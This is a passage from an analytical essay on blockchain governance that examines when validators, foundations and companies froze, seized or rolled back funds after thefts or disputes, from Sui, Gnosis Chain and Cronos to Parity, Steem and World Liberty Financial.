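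Sui's software already let each validator keep a deny list of addresses and refuse every transaction that involved them. According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, and added the attacker's addresses to a configuration file. This required no vote or change to the protocol. Sui had only 113 validators, but a commentator in wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* thought Cetus would still have been too late if it had needed to call them one by one.

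The freeze kept the money from the thief but did not return it to its owners. Mysten Labs, a company that develops Sui's software, proposed code that would let a recovery transaction skip the usual check of the owner's signature. Users objected, and the company withdrew the proposal within hours.

The idea came back within a week, this time as a public vote. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the procedure:

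1. Validators could vote yes, no or abstain for up to seven days, and could not change their votes. Each vote counted in proportion to the validator's stake.
2. The proposal would pass if more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and more of it voted yes than no.
3. If it passed, new software would let a chosen address act as each of the attacker's two addresses, for one exact transaction each. Nodes would then accept the two transfers as if the attacker had signed them.
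4. The money would go to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could move it. Cetus, the Foundation and the security firm OtterSec would hold two each.

Voting on Sui ran from 27 to 29 May, and holders of 90.9% of the stake voted in favour. On Ethereum in 2016, only 6% of all ether took part in Carbonvote. But the Sui figure overstates how many people made a choice, because most people who stake Sui's currency lend it to a validator, whose vote covers all of it. Owners who disagreed could move their stake to another validator, but if they never heard of the vote, their stake counted for whichever side their validator picked.

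The rules also set a low bar, since yes votes from little more than a quarter of the stake would have been enough if barely half of it had voted. This made no difference because the majority was so large, but it would matter in a closer dispute decided by the same procedure.

The Sui Foundation left its own stake out of the vote count to stay neutral, but it organised the vote and agreed to lend Cetus money to repay its users. It also held two of the six keys, though it promised to sign only if the other holders could not. It told Blockworks that neither it nor Mysten Labs could control validators. Blockworks was sceptical, because each validator had a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, and might find a strong suggestion from the Foundation hard to refuse.

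The freeze also reduced trust in Sui. Marc Zeller, who leads governance work at the lending application Aave, wrote afterward that Aave would never operate on Sui. In the short term, such reactions did not outweigh the $162 million and the sympathy for Cetus's users.

### Gnosis Chain: a fork over $9.4 million

On 3 November 2025, an attacker stole about $128 million from Balancer across several chains, including about $9.4 million on Gnosis Chain. A board that governs Gnosis Chain's bridges stopped the chain's main tokens from leaving. Validators then installed a soft fork that blocked transactions from the attacker's address. As on Sui, neither the attacker nor the owners could then access the money.

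On 12 December Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at the company that built Gnosis Chain, asked validators to install a hard fork that would recover the Balancer funds. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* quotes his warning that nodes that did not follow the majority of the stake "will get penalized". The chain ordinarily penalizes absent validators this way, but the penalty gave objectors the same reason to go along that Ethereum's miners had in 2016.

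DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack* reports that a majority of validators updated their software before the 22 December deadline. According to HODL FM, the fork moved the frozen money to a recovery wallet controlled by GnosisDAO, the token-holders who direct the project's spending.

Elem and Talmon count this as a community decision, but nobody held a binding vote. *Who can govern Gnosis Chain*, a post on the project's forum, explains that the chain has no formal procedure for approving upgrades. A hard fork avoids a split only if validators, software teams, applications, bridge operators and other key parties all accept it. According to Gnosis's documentation, GnosisDAO does not control the chain directly. The company wrote the new software and set the date, and validators then decided by installing it.

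Schommers argued that the fork left immutability intact because it did "not affect chain history". The fork removed no blocks, but it did move a balance without its owner's key, as Ethereum's fork had. Ignas, a pseudonymous commentator, thought the harm had already happened in November, when validators agreed to block an address.

Other users complained of unequal treatment, because victims of earlier thefts on the chain had received no such help. One feared that the fork would open "a Pandora's box". Lefteris Karapetsas, who founded a portfolio-tracking program, replied that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". Schommers himself hoped that validators would eventually lose the ability to censor transactions. Until then, he wanted the community to discuss when to use that ability.

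The amount was far below the $58 million average and about 7% of the $138 million deposited in the chain's applications. It was enough to motivate a fork because the fork was easy for its supporters. The soft fork had removed any hurry, a single company could write the new software, and hardly anyone stood to lose except the thief. The main drawbacks were delays. Recovery came seven weeks after the theft, and the work held up an upgrade meant to keep Gnosis Chain compatible with Ethereum.

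### Cronos: two hours of history discarded

On 30 August 2026 the validators of Cronos, a blockchain linked to the exchange Crypto.com, went further and discarded confirmed blocks. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs the attack from a copy of the chain that Bitquery made before Cronos stopped.

Tectonic was the largest lending application on Cronos. It held about $122 million, close to half of all deposits on the chain, and lent it to people who put up collateral. The attacker first deposited $5 million. Then, 98 times, the attacker borrowed Tectonic's own rarely traded token, TONIC, and deposited it as further collateral. The attacker then bought more TONIC with borrowed money, which raised its price almost 300-fold. Tectonic's program valued the collateral at the new price, and at 12:49 UTC the attacker borrowed $120.4 million, all the cash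 in nine lending pools.

The Cronos team noticed the theft after about 36 minutes. Validators stopped the chain at 14:32, 103 minutes after the theft and 83 seconds after the attacker's last transfer through a bridge. When the chain restarted that evening, it continued from the last block before the attack. Cronos Network (2026) called this a "validator-consensus emergency action". The episode lasted about 11 hours, too short for a public vote like Sui's.

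The rollback discarded 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions. The team reported that this reversed about $111.2 million of the theft, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Another $9.19 million had already left the chain, so the rollback couldn't recover it. Bitquery traced $8.3 million of that to four wallets on Ethereum. By 3 September their owner had sent nearly all of it through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's money to hide where it came from.

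The rollback also erased every other transaction in those two hours. In one 17-minute period around the price manipulation, 236 addresses made 638 trades in a single TONIC market, and only three were the attacker's. Anyone who had traded in the erased blocks lost their profits and recovered their losses. The attacker benefited too, because the rollback restored the $5 million that had served as collateral.

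Rewriting Cronos's history also changed who bears the loss. It refilled Tectonic's pools but did not reverse the bridges' payments on Ethereum, so a loss of millions has presumably passed from Tectonic's depositors to whoever backs the bridges, or to the issuers of the tokens that crossed them. A week after the attack, Cronos was still working with exchanges and bridges to make their records match the new history.

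The team said it had weighed "the finality users expect from a chain against the funds at risk". It compared the rollback with a restart that would have left the attacker with the money. Sui and Gnosis Chain had taken a third option, moving only the stolen balances. That would have been harder on Cronos, though perhaps not impossible. About $42 million was in a contract that the attacker controlled, but another $60 million was in a trading pool, mixed with other people's money. The validators chose the rollback, which was faster but left bystanders bearing part of the harm.

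Although no mathematical law forbids rewinding Bitcoin or Ethereum, Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that they are safe from this mainly because nobody could coordinate thousands of independent miners or validators. This explanation fits their recent record, but Bitcoin was once small enough for its miners to do something similar.

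### Other chains

In August 2010 somebody used an arithmetic bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the supply was supposed to be limited to 21 million. Bitcoin's developers published corrected software within hours. Miners who installed it built a new branch without the faulty block, and by the next day their branch had overtaken the old one.

| Chain and date | Trigger | Override | Who decided | Effect on bystanders |
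|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, August 2010 | A bug created 184 billion coins | Miners replaced the faulty block and those after it | Developers, then miners | Miners lost the rewards from about 50 blocks, and payments in them needed confirming again |
| VeChain, December 2019 | Theft | Validators blocked listed addresses | Validators, after a community vote | Little, since the block covered only listed addresses |
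| BNB Chain, October 2022 | $570 million theft through a bridge | Halt, with a blacklist written into the software | The project asked all validators to stop | Everyone's payments stopped |
| Sonic, November 2025 | The Balancer theft | Freeze of suspected accounts | Sonic Labs, the developer | Little, since the freeze covered only suspected accounts |
| Flow, December 2025 | Counterfeit tokens, with $3.9 million taken out | Halt, limits on 1,060 accounts, destruction of the counterfeits | Validators and a governance council | Everyone's payments stopped, but no legitimate ones disappeared |
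| Stellar, October 2025 and February 2026 | A protocol bug, then a theft from an application | Freeze of certain entries in the ledger | Validators | Only transactions that touched those entries failed |

Bitcoin's case differs from the others because the override restored a rule that the code had failed to enforce. People who bought bitcoin were counting on the 21 million limit, and a strict reading of "code is law" would have left them with a currency that somebody had just inflated far beyond it. The case supports De Filippi's distinction between what a program does and what its users understood they were being promised. It also shows that Bitcoin's reputation for never undoing a payment depends partly on people overlooking this reversal in its second year.

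Changpeng Zhao, then head of the exchange Binance, announced the halt on BNB Chain. "We have asked all validators to temporarily suspend BSC," he wrote, using the chain's older name (Fortune, 2022). BNB Chain later titled its account of the episode *A Decentralized Response*, but Elem and Talmon list it among the actions of a few key holders. Both descriptions are partly right, since many validators had to comply but one project made the request.

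Flow's validators took longer to act. According to a post on Binance, the attack began at 23:25 Pacific time on 26 December, and they halted the network at 05:23 the next morning, almost six hours later. Even so, they avoided a rollback because they could identify the counterfeit tokens and the accounts that had received them.

People who override a blockchain's rules can make programming mistakes too, as Sonic's freeze showed. Sonic's developers blocked the suspected accounts within two hours, which stopped those accounts from sending money directly. But the token contracts also accepted a signed permission that lets another address withdraw the money. The attacker signed permissions for an unfrozen address and got away with 78.5% of the funds.

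### Chains with a freeze function ready to use

Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit. It found that 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. Together they are about 21% of the chains.

Validators on the other 131 chains could still impose a freeze by installing new software, as Gnosis Chain's did. An existing freeze function mostly saves time, but that may determine whether an override is possible during a theft that lasts an hour or two. The scan is therefore better evidence of how quickly operators could act than of whether they could.

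VeChain objected to being on the list. Bybit had described it as having "hidden freezing capabilities", and VeChain replied that it had a blocklist, which validators enforce and its community voted to approve in December 2019 after a theft. It said no administrator held a key that could by itself freeze an account. Elem and Talmon accept this explanation and count VeChain as one of their five votes.

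The list's label makes little difference to people already on it, because their money is frozen either way. Whether a community or one administrator controls the list matters more to people who could be added later, because a community is harder to persuade. The 2019 vote only partly settles how protected they are. If validators can add new addresses under that approval, they can now override the rules without asking the community again. If each addition needs a new vote, VeChain's users have much more protection than Bybit's label suggests.

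Stellar's validators have frozen ledger entries in two emergencies. Stellar (2026) describes a proposal, CAP-77, to make freezing a formal command, with a validators' vote scheduled for 6 May 2026. This would make the next freeze easier. It would also give people notice, before they put money on the chain, that validators can freeze entries. The users whose entries were frozen in 2025 got no such notice.

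## Large thefts that were never reversed

Most of the attacks in which nobody intervened were small, so it was easy to leave them alone. But since the 2016 fork, Ethereum's users have also left much larger losses unreversed, including 513,000 ether locked in faulty wallets in 2017 and most of the $1.5 billion that thieves stole from an exchange in 2025. These cases are the best evidence that supporters of binding code have.

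### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies wrote one of the main programs for running an Ethereum node and also offered a wallet that paid out only when several people signed. The wallets relied on one shared smart contract, called a library, for the code that moved money. In November 2017 somebody claimed ownership of the library, which its authors had mistakenly allowed, and then deleted it.

Suppose Ana and two colleagues kept 100 ether in such a wallet. The ledger still showed the 100 ether, and their keys still produced valid signatures. But they couldn't spend the ether, because the wallet relied on instructions stored at the library's address, and those were gone. The same thing happened to everyone else who used the library. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* reports 587 frozen wallets.

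In April 2018 a developer published Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999 (*EIP-999*), which would have placed a patched library at the old address that nobody could claim or delete. This required a hard fork, but a less drastic one than in 2016, because it would have moved no balances and the owners would still have signed for their own withdrawals. There was also no thief or innocent buyer of stolen coins who would have lost anything.

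Many people still objected. One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion wrote that "Ethereum is as immutable as you design it to be" and that Parity had designed its wallets to depend on a library somebody could delete, and promised to keep an unforked chain running if the proposal went ahead. Another called the plan a transfer of hundreds of millions of dollars from everyone else who owned ether, because unlocking coins makes the rest less scarce. In this view, people who wanted reversible payments should use applications that offer them and leave the protocol alone.

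People who were willing to compromise on immutability disagreed about how to do it. A separate proposal, EIP-867, would have set up a general procedure for recovering lost funds. A participant in the *EIP-999* thread pointed out that some people wanted this procedure but no special treatment for Parity, while others would accept a single exception but not a procedure that invited more. The participant opposed both because people would have to make the decisions outside the blockchain, where others could bribe or threaten them.

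Parity had a strong motive to push for the proposal because it had reportedly lost access to $98 million of the $145 million it had raised for a new project, Polkadot. Owners of the frozen wallets could take part in an informal vote by signing with the ether they could not spend. Bitcoinist reported 330 votes against the proposal, 300 in favour and 9 neutral. Each vote counted in proportion to the ether behind it, so the result was about 55% against and 39% in favour. The vote was not binding, and the proposal's author had not endorsed it, but it showed that a fork would probably split the chain.

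Parity then announced that it had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain", according to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH*. The company could still have released forked software, but it would have recovered its money only on a chain that other people might abandon. It may therefore have held back as much out of financial self-interest as out of loyalty.

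### Bybit and the call for a rollback

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from the exchange Bybit's cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. They had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers (TRM Labs, *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, 2026). The staff thought they were approving an ordinary transfer, but their signatures gave the thieves control of the wallet.

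Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support rolling back Ethereum to help Bybit. Tim Beiko, who coordinates the work of Ethereum's protocol developers, replied that this was not practical. The DAO's thief had been unable to spend the stolen ether for a month, whereas Bybit's thieves could spend theirs at once. Nothing on the chain had malfunctioned either, since nodes had processed the theft like any other payment with valid signatures.

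An override a few days later would have hurt people other than the thieves. Suppose the thieves sold 100 of the stolen ether to a trader for bitcoin, and the trader sold it to Ana. Taking the ether from Ana would punish an innocent buyer. A rollback would return the ether to Bybit and cancel Ana's purchase, but the thieves would keep the bitcoin, because rewriting Ethereum can't undo a payment on Bitcoin. The trader would lose both the ether and the bitcoin. Cronos's validators faced a small version of this problem in 2026, when they discarded two hours of history. People on Ethereum settle far more trades with other chains and with banks, so a rollback of several days would have left many people in the trader's position.

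Exchanges and token issuers froze only about $43 million of the Bybit money, or 3% of the total. Bybit kept paying its customers with the help of loans and ether from large holders. This made an override less urgent, since it would mainly have benefited the company and its lenders.

### Which of Binance's stolen coins anyone could stop

On 29 October 2026, thieves emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, most of them within about 20 minutes. Estimates of the loss range from $6.3 billion to $6.43 billion. Within hours, the tracing firm TRM Labs compiled a list of who froze what. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reproduces that list.

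| Who acted | What they stopped | First action (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | About 1.77 billion of its dollar token, USDT | 21:01 |
| Circle | About 825 million USDC | 21:04 |
| Ripple | 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD | 22:01 |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 | 22:10 |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million | 00:08 the next day |

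The frozen funds come to about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the theft. Nearly all of this was in tokens whose issuers had written a blocklist into the contract beforehand, so the freezes broke no promise. Nobody froze the 18,270 bitcoins or the ether on Ethereum itself. Ripple could block its dollar token but not the 233 million stolen XRP, the currency of the XRP Ledger. Two days later, those coins, worth about $296 million, were still at the address where the thieves had put them.

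The thieves paid about 14% above the market price to swap tokens that somebody could freeze for ether, which has no issuer. They gave about 325 million USDT for 122,300 ether, or $2,657 each, when ether was trading at about $2,325. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, they had every reason to think carefully, so the premium is good evidence that informed people expected Ethereum's validators not to intervene.

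Some validators also profited from the sale. According to a Bitquery analysis cited by Novaknown, the thieves lost about $119 million on bad prices. Block builders and validators collected $29.5 million of this, and trading bots and other arbitrage traders collected another $59.9 million. A validator who left the thieves alone could therefore earn money from them while following the rules.

Arbitrum is the exception on the list because its council took ether, which has no issuer. Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and sends its records there. Its constitution gives emergency powers to a council of 12, any nine of whom can act, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The council replaced the contract that passes transactions from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that let the council send two transactions as though the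 thieves had signed them. Those transactions moved the coins to an address nobody could spend from, and the council then restored the old contract. It had used the same power in April 2026 against a thief who robbed the application KelpDAO.

Returning the money takes much longer than seizing it. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) describes the proposal that Binance put to Arbitrum's token-holders on 5 November, which was estimated to take 49 days. Three Binance companies offered the council's members and Arbitrum's developers unlimited compensation for any resulting legal claims. The proposal also stops if a court forbids the transfer. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by 2 December holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, above the minimum of 150 million. Voting was due to close two days later, and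 no coins could move for at least 18 days after that.

### THORChain's votes

Thieves holding ether or other coins that nobody has frozen often want bitcoin, and THORChain lets them swap one for the other without a company's permission. A customer sends ether to a vault that the network's node operators control together, and the operators, who earn a share of the fees, release bitcoin from another vault. 蕃新聞 reported that by early November the Binance thieves had moved out about 80% of the stolen SOL, Solana's currency, and were using THORChain to turn it into bitcoin.

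THORChain's operators had already disagreed about whether to let stolen ether through. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, a few nodes voted to halt ether trading, and a few others quickly reversed the halt.

A handful of node operators decided the matter both times. The others may have trusted them to decide, missed the vote, or preferred not to leave a record that a prosecutor could read. The result is poor evidence that THORChain's operators share a principle of neutrality, because some of them wanted to stop the trade and those who reopened it would have lost fees in a halt.

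A halt is also much milder than taking coins from a thief. It would have left the stolen ether where it was and made the thieves look for another route, but it would also have shut out every honest customer who wanted to trade ether. Operators who disagreed about a halt would presumably have found it even harder to agree on a seizure.

### Three explanations for restraint

Ethereum's users may have left these losses unreversed because they believe nobody should alter a ledger, or because too many independent people would have had to act together, which is the explanation Daodu favours. Or the stolen money may have mixed with other people's before anyone could act.

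The Bybit theft could have gone unreversed for any of three reasons, so the case cannot show which one was decisive. Many of Ethereum's users opposed a rollback on principle, thousands of validators would have had to agree to one, and the thieves were already moving the ether.

In the Binance theft, the same thieves held ether on Ethereum and on Arbitrum on the same night. Nine council members were enough to take 8,426 ether on Arbitrum, while on Ethereum the thieves kept more than 420,000, some of which they had bought after the theft. The size of the loss doesn't explain the difference, since the thieves kept the larger sum. A better explanation is that Arbitrum had a small council that already had the power to act, which supports the view that a rule is safer when many independent people must agree to break it. Mixing can't explain why nobody took back the XRP, which sat unmixed at a known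 address for at least two days.

The Parity case best distinguishes between the explanations. The frozen ether never moved, so it could not mix with anyone else's, and there was no deadline for recovering it. Ethereum's operators could also coordinate a software change when they agreed on it. They had installed an ordinary hard fork in October 2017, weeks before the wallets froze, and have installed many since. But in 2018 many of them did not want the change that would have released the ether, and at least one was ready to keep the old chain going. The number of independent operators mattered because it gave opponents a way to resist.

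Some people may have opposed the Parity proposal out of self-interest rather than principle. It would have raised the supply of spendable ether by about half a percent. If the total value of all ether stayed the same, someone who owned 1,000 ether and had never used a Parity wallet would have lost about 5 ether's worth of money and gained nothing. Defending immutability in 2018 cost most of its defenders nothing and may have saved them a little money. So the Parity case rules out mixing and practical difficulty as complete explanations, but it doesn't show how many people would have held to the principle at their own expense.

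### Was the temptation ever as large again?

The Bybit theft was about 30 times as large in dollars as the theft from The DAO. But an override damages a currency's reputation, which affects every coin, so the stolen share of the supply is a better measure of the temptation to override than the dollar amount.

Let P be the total value of all ether and s the share that a thief holds. Everyone else's ether is worth (1 − s) × P. If they take the thief's share back and the price falls by a fraction d as a result, they own all the ether, now worth (1 − d) × P. As a group they come out ahead when

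1 − d > 1 − s, or d < s

An override is therefore profitable if the percentage of the supply it recovers is larger than the percentage by which the loss of trust lowers the price. This test leaves out legal fees, the work of coordinating the override, and the possibility that the thief would have crashed the price by selling, but it allows a comparison between years.

About 82 million ether existed at the time of the fork in July 2016. Ethereum started with 72 million, and miners had received 5 more for each of the 1.92 million blocks before the fork, which makes 81.6 million. The rest came from smaller rewards for valid blocks that were slightly too late to join the main chain.

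| Loss | Ether | Total supply at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.69 million | 82 million | 4.5% |
| Parity, 2017 | 513,000 | 95.5 million | 0.54% |
| Bybit, 2025 | 401,000 | 120.5 million | 0.33% |
| Binance, 2026 | 420,000 | About 121 million | 0.35% |

Bybit also lost tokens that represent ether on deposit with validators. Counting those as ether raises its share to about 0.43%. The Binance row shows what the thieves held on Ethereum after their purchases, so it overstates how much ether they stole.

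The DAO's share was about eight times Parity's and more than ten times Bybit's. Jentzsch's figures imply a price of $12.50 per ether in 2016, which made all ether worth about $1 billion. A 1% fall in the price would have cost its owners $10 million, compared with the $46 million stolen. In February 2025, at around $2,800 per ether, a 1% fall would have cost them $3.4 billion, more than twice what Bybit lost. Parity doesn't fit the formula, because no thief held the ether. Unlocking it would mostly have shifted value from other owners to the victims, without making owners as a whole any richer.

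The victims were also a much larger part of the community in 2016. The DAO's investors had put in about 14% of all ether, when Ethereum had few users. In 2025 and 2026 the direct victims were exchanges, which promised to cover their customers' losses.

On this measure Ethereum's users have never again faced a temptation close to that of The DAO, and the one time they did, most of them broke the rule. This affects how much anyone can learn from their later restraint. Suppose an investor thinks a community is equally likely to be firm, meaning that it never overrides the rules, or calculating, meaning that it does so when this pays. After a theft the size of Bybit's, a firm community certainly refuses to intervene. A calculating one refuses too, say 95% of the time, because an override would cost more than it saved. Seeing a refusal should raise the investor's confidence that the community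 is firm from 50% only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), which is about 51%

Suppose the theft is so large that a calculating community would refuse to reverse it only 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the investor's confidence to 83%, whereas ten independent easy refusals would raise it only to 63%. Ana's savings contract likewise faced only easy tests until her friend offered her the boat.

The easy refusals are still good evidence that Ethereum's validators, whatever their motives, wouldn't reverse a theft of 0.4% of all ether. The record is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a theft as large, relative to the supply, as the one in 2016. That would now take about 5.4 million ether, worth roughly $12 billion at the price in early November 2026, or nearly twice everything the thieves took from Binance. A fault that trapped the validators' own deposits would be a harder test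 still, because they would have to refuse a rescue that they themselves needed.

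## Overrides that served insiders, large holders or governments

Most of the overrides described so far, such as Sui's in 2025, returned stolen money to its owners. They show that operators will break a rule for a purpose most people support. Ana's investors worried instead that somebody with power over the code would use it for their own benefit. That has happened too, and two of the best-known disputes centred on the cryptocurrency billionaire Justin Sun. In 2020 he took over a blockchain with the help of other people's coins, and in 2025 a company froze about $107 million of his.

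### Steem: a large stake and a promise not to vote

Steem is the blockchain behind Steemit, a social network whose users earn coins for their posts. When Steemit Inc. launched Steem in March 2016, it mined a large share of the coins for itself before most people could take part. *The Case For the Temporary Soft Fork* (2020), by a supporter of that fork, says the company restarted the chain after one day because its own servers had crashed overnight.

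Users tolerated this because the founders, Dan Larimer and Ned Scott, promised that the coins would pay for development and new users' accounts, and that the company would not vote with them. *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta* traces the promise to early forum posts and to page 21 of the company's 2017 plans. According to ForkLog, the company had never voted with the coins, but nothing in the code prevented it.

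Steem's users elect the validators, called witnesses, who run it. *SteemOps* (2021) explains that each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses, and that the 20 with the most support produce nearly all the blocks. All of a voter's staked coins count toward each witness they choose, so the owner of the founders' 65 million coins could give 65 million votes to each of 30 candidates. In February 2020 the most popular witness had 45.4 million votes, so that owner could have pushed that witness down to 31st place.

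On 14 February 2020 Steemit Inc. announced a partnership with the Tron Foundation, which Sun ran. The deal was actually a sale that included about 74 million coins. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on projects that token-holders govern, puts Sun's share at 30% of the supply, though other reports put it at about a fifth. The announcement mentioned moving Steem's currency to Sun's blockchain, Tron. Sun played this down the next day, but Tron kept repeating it in its publicity.

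On 23 February, according to their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, the witnesses installed a soft fork that blocked five company accounts from 12 kinds of operation, including voting, transferring coins and withdrawing them from staking. Nineteen of the top 20 witnesses ran it. They wanted to turn an agreement based on good faith into "a truly trustless one".

Sun could have evaded a block on voting alone by moving the coins to a new account and voting from there. Steem releases staked coins in 13 weekly portions, so he could have withdrawn about 4.6 million of his 60 million staked coins each week. After ten weeks he could have outvoted the most popular witness. Critics of the freeze expected only six or seven weeks' warning but thought that would be enough to prepare a defence. Freezing everything looked to them like theft from a man who had just paid about $10 million. They also pointed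 out that the "temporary" freeze had no end date. Some told the witnesses to resign to prove they weren't protecting their own paid positions.

The witnesses froze the coins to defend a promise that Sun had not made. The founders had kept it for four years, then sold the coins to Sun, who had more to gain by voting. If the founders had written the restriction into the code in 2016, it would have applied to Sun too. The witnesses tried to add it only after the sale, without asking the people who had elected them.

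### How exchange customers' coins decided the dispute

One witness had warned in *Statement on Softfork 0.22.2* that Sun didn't need the founders' coins for a takeover because he had allies among the exchanges. On 2 March, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, an exchange in which Sun had a significant interest, staked more than 42 million coins between them, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported. These were largely customers' deposits. The exchanges backed a list of 20 new witnesses, who replaced all 20 of the old ones and lifted the freeze. The exchanges' coins and the company's visible holdings now came to about 107 million, more than twice what the most popular witness had started with.

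Steemit and Tron called the freeze "criminal and illegal" and described the takeover as recovering their property. Huobi and Binance denied being bribed and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Binance's head, Changpeng Zhao, said the exchange had thought the request was for an ordinary upgrade. Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer.

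The exchanges' customers had no say in this, even though it put their withdrawals at risk. Staked coins take 13 weeks to get back, so an exchange that stakes its customers' deposits may be unable to repay everyone who asks. The takeover was also cheap because Sun's allies voted with coins they held for other people. A cost-of-attack calculation that assumes an attacker must buy or rent a majority would have overestimated its cost.

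After the exchanges withdrew, some of the old witnesses won back their places, and neither side had the 17 witnesses needed for a hard fork. Representatives of both sides met on 11 March but did not reach an agreement. On 20 March the old witnesses and their supporters started a copy of the chain called Hive. Users received as many Hive coins as they had on Steem, but the founders of Hive left out the coins that Sun had bought and many accounts that had supported his witnesses.

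The people who had left still owned coins on Steem. The replacement witnesses introduced another soft fork and, in their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, accused these holders of threatening the chain. Readers complained that the new witnesses had broken a promise never to freeze accounts, and that Steemit's votes alone would decide any appeal. In May 2020 a hard fork took 23.6 million coins, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to Hive supporters. An unknown person then diverted the coins to an exchange with a note asking it to return them to their owners.

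The elected witnesses had carried out the override in February, but by May Sun's company and the witnesses it had chosen held that power and used it to take coins from their opponents. The opponents had not stolen the coins, and the code did not prevent the seizure once one side controlled the elections. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had warned a year earlier that a few large shareholders might already control who served as witnesses.

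### Juno: a vote to take one person's coins

The Juno blockchain gave away most of its first coins in October 2021. People who had staked coins on a related chain, Cosmos Hub, received one Juno coin for each coin staked, up to 50,000. Takumi Asano, a Japanese investor, had spread his holdings over about 50 accounts and so received far more than the limit. With staking rewards, he had about 3.1 million Juno coins by the spring of 2022. He said he had invested for clients and had not set out to get around the limit.

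Other owners feared that he could crash the price by selling, or sway the chain's votes. In March they narrowly approved the idea of taking the coins. At the end of April, about 72% of the votes supported a specific plan to move the coins, then worth about $36 million, to a smart contract that token-holders controlled.

The validators installed the software, which sent the coins to an address that nobody controlled. A programmer had pasted the wrong string, and none of the chain's more than 100 validators noticed. The chain needed a second upgrade to get the coins back.

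Asano had broken no rule in the code. The programmers had meant to cap what each person received but capped each account instead, and the majority enforced the intended limit. The argument for returning The DAO's ether was similar, except that Asano had received his coins in a giveaway rather than taking them from anyone. The majority also benefited from the seizure, because it removed a large potential seller and a rival in future votes. Juno's published rules allowed such a vote and did not protect Asano from a majority that wanted him gone.

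### World Liberty Financial and Justin Sun

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company whose founders include Donald Trump and his sons. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Sun paid it $45 million for 3 billion of its WLFI tokens, and he received another billion as an adviser. Buyers could not sell their tokens at first. In July 2025 they voted to unlock a fifth of them, and trading began on 1 September.

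A week earlier, on 24 August, the company had changed the token's smart contract so that one designated address could freeze any wallet. The Defiant's *Judge Keeps Sun's World Liberty Claims In Court* (2026) reports Sun's complaint that the company neither announced the change nor held a vote on it. On 4 September, after the price had fallen 40%, Sun moved $9 million of tokens to another address. In *Billionaire Justin Sun begs Trump-backed World Liberty Financial to unfreeze $100 million*, Weiss (2025) found from blockchain data that the company then froze his wallet. Elem and Talmon put the frozen amount at $107 million.

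The two sides disagree about the reason for the freeze. World Liberty said that it had frozen 272 wallets over several days, 79% of them connected with a phishing attack, and that it suspected the owner of one wallet of misappropriating other holders' funds. Its chief executive, Zach Witkoff, later appeared to confirm that the owner was Sun. CBS News' *Trump family's World Liberty Financial sues crypto billionaire Justin Sun for defamation* (2026) reports that the company also accuses him of betting against the token and of using other people's names to buy it. According to Banking Dive, the company says it had a right to impose the freeze.

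Sun says that he only moved tokens between his own wallets. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, he alleges that executives spent months pressing him to put $200 million into the company's dollar token, USD1, and froze his WLFI after he declined. DL News' *World Liberty founders slam Justin Sun lawsuit alleging extortion, insolvency* describes two further claims. One is that the company sorted holders' addresses into at least 19 categories, and only Sun's address was in a category with a total freeze. The other is that a co-founder, Chase Herro, told him to announce that he was destroying all his tokens or face a vote to destroy them, which the company's leaders had enough tokens to win.

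No court has decided which account is true. The freeze function existed 11 days before Sun's transfer, so the company did not write it in response to the transfer. The timing is consistent with both a general precaution against theft and a plan to control a large investor.

Either way, the company could do it alone. Anyone who read the blockchain could see the change, as DL News' *Here are the four craziest details in Justin Sun’s World Liberty lawsuit* notes, but an investor who had studied the code before buying would have found no blacklist, only the company's power to replace the code. It is as if Ana had promised a one-year lock and kept the right to add her seven friends later. A cautious investor would assume that such a lock offers no protection, whatever the sales material said about decentralisation.

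The freeze was costly for Sun even if he eventually wins. At the first day's highest price of 33 cents, his 600 million unlocked tokens would have been worth $199 million. He claims $276 million in his complaint. By late August 2026 the price was about 6 cents, and the tokens were worth $37 million. Keeping them off the market may have benefited the company and every other seller.

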